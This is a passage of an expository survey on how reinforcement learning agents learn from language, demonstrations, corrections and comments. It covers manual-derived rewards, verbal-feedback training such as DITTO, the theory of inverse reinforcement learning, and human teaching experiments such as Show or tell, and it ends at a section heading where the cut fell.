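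Game manuals describe objects and what happens when the player touches them. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) turned the original Atari manuals into rewards using language models that they didn't train on the games. One model finds passages that answer questions such as "What is the objective of the game?" and "What happens when the player hits a ghost?" A larger model takes these answers as input and outputs yes or no for whether the player should hit a ghost to win. Whenever the agent touches a ghost, it earns 5 points if the output was yes and loses 5 if it was no.

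The second model has to infer things the manual doesn't state. The manual for Skiing, for example, gives the goal as finishing in the shortest time and mentions elsewhere that a player who hits a tree loses time, but it never states that hitting a tree lowers the score.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three games modified to give the whole score only at the end. With one standard algorithm, the manual raised the average score from 1,999 to 3,001 in Pac-Man, from 2 to 10 in Breakout and from −23 to −2 in Tennis. When the games gave points as usual, the manual sped up training but did not improve the final scores. This suggests that the manual mostly made up for missing rewards. Unlike LEARN's reward, a fixed bonus for touching something can change which policy is best. In these games, though, agents that earned more of the bonus also scored higher.

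The weak point was finding the objects on the screen. For the three games above, Wu and colleagues got the objects' positions from the game's memory. Their system worked from the picture alone only in Skiing, where it sometimes mistook the skier and a nearby tree for a single tree. When that happened, the agent hit the tree without losing any points, even though the language models had drawn the right conclusion about trees.

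Newer systems leave more of this work to pretrained models. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as computer code, reads a summary of how training went, and revises the code. The SIMA Team had Google's Gemini model watch a video of each attempt and score from 0 to 100 how well it fulfilled the instruction. Researchers have also inferred rewards from people's free-form comments on an agent's play.

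### Language turned into advice on actions

A program can translate sentences into a preference for certain actions in the current situation, rather than into a reward. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl did this for Frogger using the Policy Shaping formula, which multiplies the agent's estimate of the best action by the teacher's.

The researchers first trained 1,000 simulated players to move forward one row without hitting anything. For each move, the researchers recorded the action and the 3 × 3 grid of squares around the frog, and a program generated a sentence describing it, such as "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me". The program used a grammar based on what people had said while playing. The researchers then trained a translation network to reconstruct the surroundings and the action from a sentence.

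On a new map, the agent uses this network to compare every stored sentence with every possible action and find the sentence that best describes taking one of those actions in its current surroundings. The network then estimates how well that sentence fits each action, and these estimates replace the teacher's feedback in the formula. For example, if an obstacle is approaching from the side, a sentence about dodging can lead the agent to favour moving up, even on a map that no teacher has seen. The advice has less influence as training goes on, so the agent can overrule bad advice once it has enough experience.

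In 2017, agents with this advice learned three unfamiliar maps faster than agents that learned from reward alone. They also beat agents that used the same recorded moves without the sentences. On a map where obstacles covered half the squares and actions sometimes failed at random, only the agents with language settled on a good policy within 25,000 games. They did so even when 20 or 40 per cent of the training sentences came from a randomly chosen grammar rule.

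The grammar produced each sentence from the recorded surroundings and action, so the sentence contained no extra information about the game. It could only help the agent see what different situations had in common. But the agents without sentences also had no network to generalise from one situation to another, so some of the advantage may have come from the network.

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the invented sentences with 1,935 explanations written by people. Their system, A3PS, plays Frogger from the picture on the screen and has three parts. One network looks at the picture and writes a line of advice, much as other programs write captions for photographs. A second network reads the picture and the advice and scores each action. The third part is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with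 its own scores. The system combines them as

softmax(α × advice scores + (1 − α) × experience scores)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weight α starts high and falls to zero after about 6,000 games, after which the agent plays without advice.

When the game gave frequent rewards, A3PS soon found a reasonable policy, while an agent without advice performed poorly for the first 3,000 games and eventually caught up. The difference was larger when the only rewards were 400 points for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The agent without advice learned to stay where it was to avoid the penalty. A3PS learned to reach the goal and continued to do so after the advice stopped.

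These results show that human data can get an agent past a long stretch without reward, but not whether the explanations helped. Each explanation came with a recorded action, and the comparison agent had neither, so an agent trained on the 1,935 actions alone might have done just as well.

### Comments to a policy that is a language model

Harrison and Tasrin each had to build a translator because their agents couldn't process language directly, but a language model can take a comment as part of its input. In a September 2026 survey, Tayal and colleagues divide the uses of language by when it takes effect. Language can define the task before the agent starts, guide an attempt without changing the model's weights, or change the weights through training.

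Feedback kept as text works immediately and loses nothing the teacher wrote. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled a simulated robot hand that had to water a plant with a spray bottle. After a failed attempt, the researchers ran the model twice more from the same starting position. Both times, they told it that it had failed and which actions it had been trying to carry out. In one run, they also added a critique of those actions, which pointed out that the nozzle still faced away from the plant. The model succeeded in that run and failed in the other. This is only one pair of attempts, but it shows a comment changing behaviour without any training.

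A comment in the input affects the model only while it stays there. A system can save comments in memory and show them to the model again later, but this also preserves the bad ones. Training makes the change last, though it usually compresses the comment. Tayal and colleagues order the methods by how much of the text they keep. At one end, the model trains on the full critique and the improved answer. Other methods use comments only to decide which answers to keep as training examples, or reduce them to a score for each step. At the other end, methods keep only which of two answers the judge preferred. "You walked past the key, then turned the wrong way at the door" might become a score of 0.3, which the agent would also get for a completely different mistake.

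*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) introduces DITTO, a method for training a model on comments without first reducing them to numbers. The model writes a draft, and another language model, the judge, scores it and comments on it. The first model then tries again with the comment in view, and the judge scores the new attempt.

Training uses both attempts. It relies on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. In this invented example, the model writes two drafts and two retries:

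| Attempt | Score | Advantage among drafts only | Advantage among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1.34 |
| Draft 2 | 0.4 | +1 | −0.45 |
| Retry 1 | 0.6 | not included | +0.45 |
| Retry 2 | 0.8 | not included | +1.34 |

Training on scores alone would reinforce the second draft, because it was the better of two poor attempts. When the retries are added to the group, training makes both drafts less likely. For this update, the program removes the comment from the prompt and trains the model as if it had written the retry straight away, so the model learns to produce the improved answer without a comment. A second update leaves the comment in and compares only the retries with one another, so that the model gets better at using comments.

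Sun and colleagues trained a small model on ten tasks that involve imitating people. In one, two characters negotiate, and the judge's comments changed as the model improved. Early on, the judge criticised a seller for using dismissive language and never offering the buyer a workable deal. After 100 training steps, the judge criticised the seller in the same scenario for bonus schemes that were too complicated.

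The average score across the ten tasks was 0.53 before training, 0.68 after training on scores alone and 0.73 with DITTO. DITTO did better than score-only training on eight tasks and slightly worse on two. With about 100 test questions per task, differences of one or two points mean little, but on three tasks the gain was 11 to 14 points. Those three have fixed correct answers, so the model can't have gained there just by learning to produce answers the judge rates highly. Some of the improvement may still come from retries, which score-only training didn't have.

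DITTO also did better at keeping a character's secrets in the negotiations. Score-only training made the model worse at this because secrecy had little effect on the overall score, whereas a comment can mention a leaked secret directly.

Training on retries creates a new credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent walks correctly to the key, turns into the lava, receives a comment and succeeds on the second try. If the program credits the whole first attempt with the later success, it also rewards the step into the lava. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) handles this by identifying the step where the first attempt went wrong. Only the moves before that step share in the credit from the retry. The model writes its own comment, and the program rewards that comment with the return of the retry that follows, so comments that locate the error precisely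 become more likely.

A related approach uses the same model as both teacher and learner, but only the teacher sees the comment. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that earlier versions don't guarantee improvement and can fail to account for the later consequences of an early choice. It adapts DAgger to fix both problems and proves that the learner steadily improves as long as the teacher is better on average.

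All of these methods depend on good comments. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow critiques may also follow wrong ones, and that a model judging its own work tends to miss the errors that misled it.

### What pretraining changed

The BabyAI agents had to learn the word "ball" from scratch, and so did much larger systems until recently. The SIMA Team's first agent, from 2024, learned its language entirely from annotated gameplay and could follow only instructions that used words from that data. It had learned the word "campfire" in its training games but struggled to find a campfire in ASKA, a Viking survival game with a different visual style. Its successor, which is built on Gemini, found the campfire. It could also go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato" and chop down a tree when the instruction was an axe emoji and a tree emoji. It could follow instructions in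 French or Mandarin, even though all of its gameplay training was in English.

An agent may understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out. Before training on gameplay, two versions of Gemini completed only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the tasks in the team's games, despite considerable work on the prompts. After that training, the agent came close to human performance on most kinds of task. It remained weak at combat, which includes hunting deer that run away if the player is too slow.

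Newer models have the same difficulty in simpler games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared models that take both text and images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with agents that had each learned a single Atari game from reward. The specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) had 13 models write a complete program to play each of a set of simple games. The average score was 0.155 out of 1, and the main problem was turning what was on the screen into a good series of moves, rather than recognising it.

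A model can compensate for slow reactions by writing a program. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Astra played short games that don't pause while the model thinks. To open a safe with rotating gears, it wrote a script that measured how fast each gear turned and released the clutch at the predicted moment. A similar script for balancing a ball on a tilting board failed.

Pretraining also can't fully supply the meanings of words that are specific to one game. The Pac-Man manual advises staying close to an "energy pill" before eating it. Wu and colleagues' system couldn't locate energy pills on the screen, so the advice had no effect on the agent. Human players have the same problem with an unfamiliar game, but they can often work out its rules from another player's advice.

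Sometimes the game itself helps the agent connect words to actions. In The Gunk, the player cleans up black and red slime with a suction tool, which the SIMA Team's agent had never seen in training. From the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. Where a game gives no such hint, someone has to explain the term or the agent has to learn it by playing. Longer instructions don't necessarily help. Tayal and colleagues note that success depends on whether the agent can connect the words precisely enough to things it can see and do.

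## What theory says each signal can tell the learner

Whatever form it takes, teaching gives the learner evidence about what the teacher wants. Suppose the learner starts with a list of candidate reward functions and gives each one, r, a probability P(r). When the teacher provides a signal c, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability

P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) P(r′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. A candidate becomes more probable if a teacher with that reward in mind would have been likely to give that signal. To work out P(c | r), the learner needs a model of how teachers behave.

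### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for many kinds of signal. The teacher chooses from a set of options and usually picks one that leads to a high reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over the options. The function ψ maps each option, such as a sentence or a button press, to a trajectory the agent could follow, because rewards are defined only for trajectories. β measures the teacher's reliability. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, so the learner can't conclude anything. When β is very large, the teacher always chooses the best option, so the learner can rule out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

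The options a person chooses among depend on the signal. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all the trajectories they could have produced, and someone correcting a robot arm chooses among all the ways they could have pushed it. Someone who switches a robot off chooses a trajectory in which it stays where it is over the one it was about to carry out.

With language, the options are the other sentences the teacher could have used. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, so the robot can infer that it should go somewhere. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning.

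The learner rarely sees all the options the demonstrator had, so it has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions. For example, a demonstrator may take a long route because the short one is dangerous, or because they couldn't manage the controls.

### Counting the rules that remain

Suppose a game has keys and balls, each either red or blue and either large or small, which makes eight kinds of object. Each kind is either good, worth 1 point, or bad, worth −1. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and the learner starts by treating them all as equally likely. The teacher knows that red objects are good and blue ones are bad.

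The agent heads for a large blue ball, and the teacher steers it to a large red ball instead. If the teacher never makes mistakes, the red ball must be at least as good as the blue one. This eliminates only the 64 rules in which the red ball is bad and the blue one is good, and leaves 192. If the learner also knows that the teacher steps in only when the new target is better, the red ball must be good and the blue one bad, which leaves 64 rules.

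A less reliable teacher rules nothing out completely. At β = 1, with the two balls as the only options, the correction gives these probabilities:

| Red ball | Blue ball | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Good | Good | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bad | Good | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The probability that the red ball is good rises from 0.5 to only 0.69.

Suppose a reliable teacher demonstrates by collecting a large red ball, a small red ball and a large red key. These three kinds must be good, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible rules. If the teacher also walked past two kinds of blue object with plenty of time to collect them, those must be bad, and 8 rules remain. If the room held all eight kinds and the teacher had time to collect every good object, one demonstration could identify the rule.

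The sentence "only red objects are good" eliminates 255 of the 256 possible rules. This provides 8 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possible rules. The demonstration provides 3 or 5 bits and the correction provides 0.4 or 2, depending on what the learner can assume about the teacher.

These figures change if the learner doesn't know the word "red". Suppose it knows only that the word names a colour, shape or size. "Red" could then mean red, blue, key, ball, large or small, so the sentence leaves six rules. If the word could refer to any group of objects at all, the sentence leaves all 256. The correction and the demonstration contain no words, so the learner gets as much from them as before. They can also show what the word means:

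| Signal | Rules left from this signal alone | Rules left if the learner has also heard "only red objects are good" but doesn't know "red" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 6 |
| Correction, red ball at least as good | 192 | 5 |
| Correction, red ball better | 64 | 1 |
| Demonstration, three objects collected | 32 | 1 |
| Demonstration, two blue objects also left behind | 8 | 1 |

A correction that would otherwise leave 64 rules is enough to identify the right one, because the two balls differ only in colour.

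A confident misreading does more harm than uncertainty. If the learner is sure that "red" means "large", it discards the correct rule and keeps a wrong one, and later evidence can't restore the correct rule unless the learner reconsiders rules it has discarded.

The sentence works so well partly because the rule is simple and English has a word for it. If the good objects had nothing in common, the teacher would have to list them. A learner that already expected a simple rule would also learn more from actions. If it considered only the six single-property rules, the three red objects in the demonstration would be enough to identify the correct rule.

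The count also covers only what the teacher wants, not the skill needed to do it. An agent that copies a route can still make compounding errors.

### Why demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous

Once rewards can take any value, infinitely many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two reasons why it has no unique answer. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. And multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best. LEARN's extra reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so nobody could tell from watching a perfect player whether the player was earning it.

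Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ambiguity about the demonstrator's goal needn't matter if the aim is only to imitate them. It matters when the learner has to know that goal, for instance to act well in a new situation. If every red object in the training room is a ball and every blue one is a key, no number of demonstrations there will show the learner whether colour or shape counts, so it would have to guess what to do with a blue ball.

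More feedback of other kinds may not help either. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave questions open that feedback from a second environment would resolve, because an environment's layout limits the possible trajectories and therefore the trade-offs a teacher can show.

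They also compared feedback types in a single grid game. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that the teacher's move was at least as good as every alternative at each step. A correction, or a choice between two trajectories, gives only one such comparison. With unlimited feedback, choices between trajectories did best, because they can show which of two poor trajectories is worse, whereas demonstrations only separate the best play from everything else. Jeon and colleagues similarly found in their own tests that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons helped later with fine-tuning.

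Larian and colleagues then wrote a teaching program that first picks layouts that complement each other and then picks feedback within them. In a game with lava, it needed 5.5 layouts on average when teaching by demonstration. Agents taught this way played almost perfectly on layouts they hadn't seen, while agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. The program knew the true reward and every training layout, so the result shows what good teaching can achieve rather than what people are likely to do.

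Under stronger assumptions, demonstrations can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for a demonstrator who acts somewhat randomly, in a way the learner can model, if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different environments or use two different discount factors. Such a demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is.

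This depends on the right model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a steady rate, while psychologists have found that people often do neither. If the model is wrong, the learner may treat a person's impatience or caution as part of what they value.

### Teaching and merely playing

A teacher can reduce the ambiguity by choosing examples carefully. To teach someone what even numbers are, 2, 18 and 202 make better examples than 2, 2 and 2, though all of them are even. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, apply this idea to demonstrations. In their model, a teacher chooses a trajectory j with probability

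P(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α

where P(R | j) is the probability that an observer would give the true reward R after seeing j. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the clearest trajectory.

They tested the model with 58 people in a grid game where orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or cost two points, giving eight possible rules. One group played for points. The other group also earned points for how well another person would do on a different grid after watching them. The first group took efficient routes. The teaching group walked over more of the safe colours and doubled back more often, revisiting squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. An existing inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching group's routes, even though it assumed that people were only playing.

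A learner can learn more from a demonstration if it knows the demonstrator is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. When the grass is allowed too, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route. If the robot starts out undecided and sees this person on the pavement, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises from one half to two thirds. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that knows the person is teaching can conclude that the grass is forbidden.

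A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher can become certain of something false, whereas one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker only ends up less certain than it could have been. Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher can never turn out better than the opposite mistake. The proof covers any task where the person and the robot want the same outcome. It assumes that the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it thinks it is dealing with, and that teaching helps a robot that doesn't expect it at least as much as ordinary behaviour would.

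Milli and Dragan then tested both assumptions on data from the coloured-tile game. Even when people were trying to teach, the program that assumed ordinary play identified the right rule slightly more often, although the difference wasn't significant. They think this may be because people differ in how much they adapt their behaviour for a learner. It is therefore safer to assume that a demonstrator is just playing, unless there is good evidence about how that person teaches.

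### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

A teacher who uses words has to choose between telling the learner what to do and what is valuable. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studied this choice in a game about picking mushrooms. The learner visits a patch with three different mushrooms and picks one. A mushroom's color is worth 2 points if green, 0 if red and −2 if blue, and its pattern is worth 1 point if spotted, 0 if solid and −1 if striped.

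An instruction names a mushroom, such as "take the spotted red one". The learner takes that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random, so an instruction specifies part of a policy. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2", which is part of the reward function. The learner then favours mushrooms with features it believes are valuable.

The teacher sees only the first patch, but the learner may go on to visit others alone. If it visits H patches in total, the average value of an utterance is

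U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

where U_present is the expected reward in the first patch and U_future is the expected reward in a random patch. Sumers and colleagues call H the horizon.

For example, suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. The formula gives these values:

| Utterance | First patch | Later patches | Average, H = 1 | Average, H = 2 | Average, H = 4 |
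|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best if the learner picks only once. It helps little in later patches, because the spotted red mushroom appears in only a third of them. "Green is worth 2" is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but about three quarters of all patches have at least one, so it becomes the best thing to say when there are four patches. Instructions become more useful relative to descriptions when a patch contains more mushrooms, because it is harder to single out the best one by describing a feature.

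Sumers and colleagues tested whether people choose in this way by asking participants to advise tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. Participants chose from nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The 99 people who passed comprehension and attention checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four, and more than nine in ten used both.

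The researchers then gave the advice to simulated learners. One took it literally and earned an average of 0.79 in new patches, where perfect choices would have earned 1.75. Another inferred from the advice what values the adviser probably had in mind and how many patches the adviser was thinking about, and it earned 0.94. On average, it earned 0.42 more than the literal learner from instructions but 0.07 less from descriptions.

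The loss on descriptions occurred because the learner doubted people who were telling the truth. In the researchers' model, a teacher who cares only about the tourist's score may exaggerate and say that spots are worth 2, so the learner allowed for exaggeration. But participants nearly always gave the true value.

Advice also sped up ordinary learning by trial and error. Over 25 picks, a learner without advice scored 12.1 points less than perfect play. When given one piece of advice at the start, the literal learner fell short by 10.2 points and the learner that estimated the horizon fell short by 9.6.

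Both kinds of advice in this experiment were in words, so it is better evidence about the level of advice than about the medium. Pointing at the spotted red mushroom would have had the same effect as the instruction. The learners also knew what every word meant and made only one decision per patch, so they never had to plan a route.

### Bounds for learning from comments

In the mushroom game, the teacher speaks once. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that instead receives a comment after each attempt and never sees a reward. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and drops those that don't fit the comments.

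How quickly the learner improves depends on what the comments contain. In one of their examples, the learner must find a hidden sequence of L steps, each with |S| possibilities. The table applies their results to the earlier grid game, which has seven keys and a 20-move solution, and assumes that only one sequence works. The figures ignore constant factors and give only the order of magnitude of the difficulty.

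| What the teacher tells the learner | Difficulty | Seven keys, 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | \|S\|^L | 80 quadrillion |
| Where the first mistake is | \|S\| × L | 140 |
| What the first mistake should have been | L | 20 |
| The whole correct sequence | 1 | 1 |

Pointing out the first mistake removes almost all the difficulty, because the learner can then solve one step at a time. A correction also means the learner doesn't have to try all seven keys at each step.

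A complete demonstration is best here because the learner needs one fixed sequence, and the demonstration contains all of it. In the game with eight kinds of object, the learner needed a rule that also covered objects the demonstrator hadn't touched, so a single sentence gave it more information than a demonstration did.

The measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which hypotheses that fit all the earlier comments still disagree about the reward for the next attempt. If this dimension is d, then after T attempts the total reward that Xu and colleagues' algorithm has lost, compared with always making the best choice, is at most about

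T^(3/4) × √d

multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, and by logarithmic terms. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. It does so slowly: halving the guaranteed average takes about 16 times as many attempts. If the learner measures the mismatch between comments and hypotheses with a squared error, four times as many are enough.

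They also proved that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from reward, as long as the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as the reward would. But the dimension can overstate the difficulty. If a comment names the best action, the learner can stop learning, even if it has no information about the rewards of the other actions and d is infinite. Nobody has yet found a matching lower bound that would show how much feedback a learner needs.

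The guarantee requires that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list and that the learner knows what reward each hypothesis implies. The learner must also be able to tell whether a comment fits a hypothesis, so it must already understand the words. The teacher must be honest on average. Individual comments can be wrong, but in the long run a false hypothesis must not fit the comments better than the true one.

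A dishonest or mistaken teacher may do only limited harm if the learner has another source of information. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) analyses a system that helps a user choose a language model through comparisons and comments. An informative comment lowers the bound on lost reward by the comment's value, and a misleading one raises it by at most the same amount.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studies comments that the learner may misread. Its algorithm, TRACE, tries to find the user's requirements, such as "a film from the 1990s", in a list of H candidates. If comments can only show that the current guess is wrong, the number of guesses TRACE must test grows in proportion to H. If comments can also name a missing requirement, the number is roughly K/p, where K is the number of true requirements and p is the chance that the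 learner correctly extracts one from an informative comment.

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, with three requirements and 60 candidates, TRACE tested 51 guesses on average and succeeded 74 per cent of the time when the feedback did not name the requirements. When the feedback named them, it needed 18 guesses and succeeded 99 per cent of the time. With nine candidates, it always succeeded, using 9 guesses without the names and 4 with them.

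The K/p result assumes that the learner never extracts a false requirement, but the algorithm has some protection if it does. TRACE adopts an extracted requirement only if the user contradicts none of several test recommendations that satisfy it. When researchers replaced half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones in a film recommendation test, TRACE still succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the best method that adopted requirements immediately.

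TRACE can recover from a misread suggestion, but it still has to detect when a comment contradicts its current guess. When the researchers replaced the rule-based program for detecting contradictions with a language model in another film test, the share of runs that ever found an acceptable recommendation fell from 57 to 21 per cent.

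## Experiments in which people teach people

The calculations about red and blue objects assumed a teacher who makes no mistakes and a learner who draws every conclusion a signal allows. In practice, people forget to mention things when they teach and jump to conclusions when they learn. Experiments with pairs of people measure how much the learner still learns. Since the learners already know the words, differences between teaching through actions and through language come from what the teacher conveys and how the learner interprets it.

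### The same rule in words or in moves

In *Show or tell*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) built a game much like the earlier example with eight kinds of object. Each object is blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each kind is worth 1 point or −1. The learner starts in the middle of the screen, with a cluster of five objects in every corner. The learner sees the shapes and colours but not the points. The teacher sees the points too but can't move anything.

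Each pair played ten rounds. In each, the learner had 30 seconds to study the level and 8 seconds to collect objects while the teacher watched, and then both saw the score. The teacher then gave a lesson. In half of the groups, the teacher sent chat messages, which the learner couldn't answer. In the others, the teacher replayed the same level while the learner watched. After the tenth round, the researchers asked the learner what each of the eight kinds of object was worth, with "don't know" as an option.

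The 208 pairs who finished the first experiment had rules of three levels of complexity. The simplest rules depend on one feature, the intermediate ones on two and the hardest on all three. The scores below come from an existing scale for the complexity of such rules, and the examples have the same structure as the rules in the experiment:

| Complexity | Score on the scale | Good objects | Kinds a learner gets right using the best single feature |
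|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Triangles | 8 of 8 |
| Intermediate | 4 | Solid pink objects and hollow blue ones | 4 of 8 |
| High | 6 | Blue triangles and hollow pink objects | 6 of 8 |

Learners at first chose more or less at random, and they averaged 3.3 points in the last round. Those taught by chat knew the rules better, and their lead grew as the rules became more complex. The line that Sumers and colleagues fitted to the answers implies that the odds of getting an object right were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times as high for the intermediate rules and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Accuracy fell with complexity in both groups, and chat teachers also struggled to convey the hardest rules.

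Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on rules that were too simple. If the teacher collects mostly triangles, the learner may decide that all triangles are good and everything else is bad. Under the hardest rule in the table, this simpler rule is right for six of the eight kinds, so the learner scores fairly well and has little reason to doubt it. The effect was weak, though. For true rules of equal complexity, the rules that learners inferred from demonstrations were about half a point simpler on the scale than those they learned from chat (p = 0.045). Some teachers may also have simplified on purpose, because a rough rule is enough to earn points, so the result cannot be attributed to the learner alone.

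The earlier count of 256 possible rules fits this pattern, because expecting a simple rule helps a learner only if the rule is simple. Neural networks that had to develop their own ways of teaching each other also did better with language as the tasks got harder, according to *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023).

### When the teacher can't see the features

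Most chat teachers wrote about features, for instance "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". To test whether this was why chat worked, Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment, which 284 pairs finished. Some teachers could see where each object was and whether it was good or bad, but not its shape, colour or filling. The learners' screens stayed the same. The researchers dropped the hardest of the three levels of rules.

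Hiding the features made little difference to teaching by demonstration but made teaching by chat much less effective. Chat teachers had to refer to particular objects, with phrases such as "first 3 positive" or "top left the top 2 are negative". They wrote more than the other chat teachers but conveyed less. Even with the simplest rules, their learners earned fewer points over the ten rounds than learners who watched demonstrations.

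One of these teachers typed out the value of every object in every round. Words could therefore carry all the information, but few people would go to that much trouble. A few others misunderstood what the learner could see, or sent encouragement instead of teaching. Leaving those pairs out didn't change the results, and neither did changing the layout in a follow-up experiment to make it easier to refer to objects by position.

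The experiment comes close to separating the effect of using language from the effect of teaching a general rule. When teachers could see the features, a message could state a rule for every level of the game, while a demonstration covered only the objects in one level. When teachers couldn't see the features, their messages also covered only the objects in one level and lost their advantage over demonstrations. Language seems to have helped because it let teachers state a general rule, so ticking "good" beside "solid and pink" in a menu might have worked just as well.

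Most people who taught by demonstration simply played well. Of the 1,430 demonstrations in the second experiment, 1,078, or 75 per cent, earned the highest possible score for the level. The share didn't differ significantly between teachers who could see the features and teachers who couldn't. This helps explain why hiding the features did so little harm, since a teacher who only wants to collect good objects doesn't need to know what they look like to the learner.

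The learner then has to work out why the teacher chose those objects. With intermediate rules, people who gave demonstrations rated the game easy and the people watching them rated it hard, whether or not the teacher could see the features. Chat teachers and their learners both found the game easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't. Demonstration therefore took little effort from the teacher but left more of the work to the learner.

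### What equal scores can hide

An earlier version of the game had produced the same reversal with a different kind of rule. In the experiment by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell*, circles were worth points, triangles were worth nothing and squares cost points. The colour determined how many points, so that a pink circle might be worth 8 to 10 and a white one less. For half the players, pink and yellow were swapped. The experiment included 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone:

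| Teaching | What the teacher saw | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Points, shapes and colours | 100 |
| Chat | Points only | 59 |
| Demonstration | Points, shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration | Points only | 105 |
| None | No teacher | 59 |
| None, but the player could see the points | No teacher | 168 |

Learners whose chat teachers couldn't see the shapes and colours scored no better than people with no teacher. Words for shapes and colours made up 24 per cent of what the other chat teachers wrote, but 2 per cent of what these teachers wrote. They relied on words such as "right", "bottom" and "first", and often gave the value of a single object that the learner had just collected.

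When teachers could see everything, chat and demonstration led to almost the same score, but learners picked up different things. The researchers used each learner's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. Learners who had watched demonstrations more strongly preferred circles of any colour. Only those with well-informed chat teachers correctly gave extra weight to pink circles. Many of these chat teachers named the most valuable objects straight away but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

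The scores compare equal numbers of lessons, not equal amounts of teaching time. Chat teachers had no limit on how much they wrote or how long they took, while a demonstration lasted 8 seconds. Sumers and colleagues suggested conveying the general idea with demonstrations and then correcting the details with words, but they didn't test this combination.

In both experiments, "pink" and "circle" meant the same to the teacher and the learner. The advantage of chat depended on this shared vocabulary, which people who train an artificial agent can't assume. The experiments hid features from the teacher but left the learner's vocabulary intact, so they can't show how much an agent loses when it doesn't know the words. They do suggest that demonstrations are safer when it is unclear what the teacher and learner have in common.

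### How people change a demonstration in order to teach

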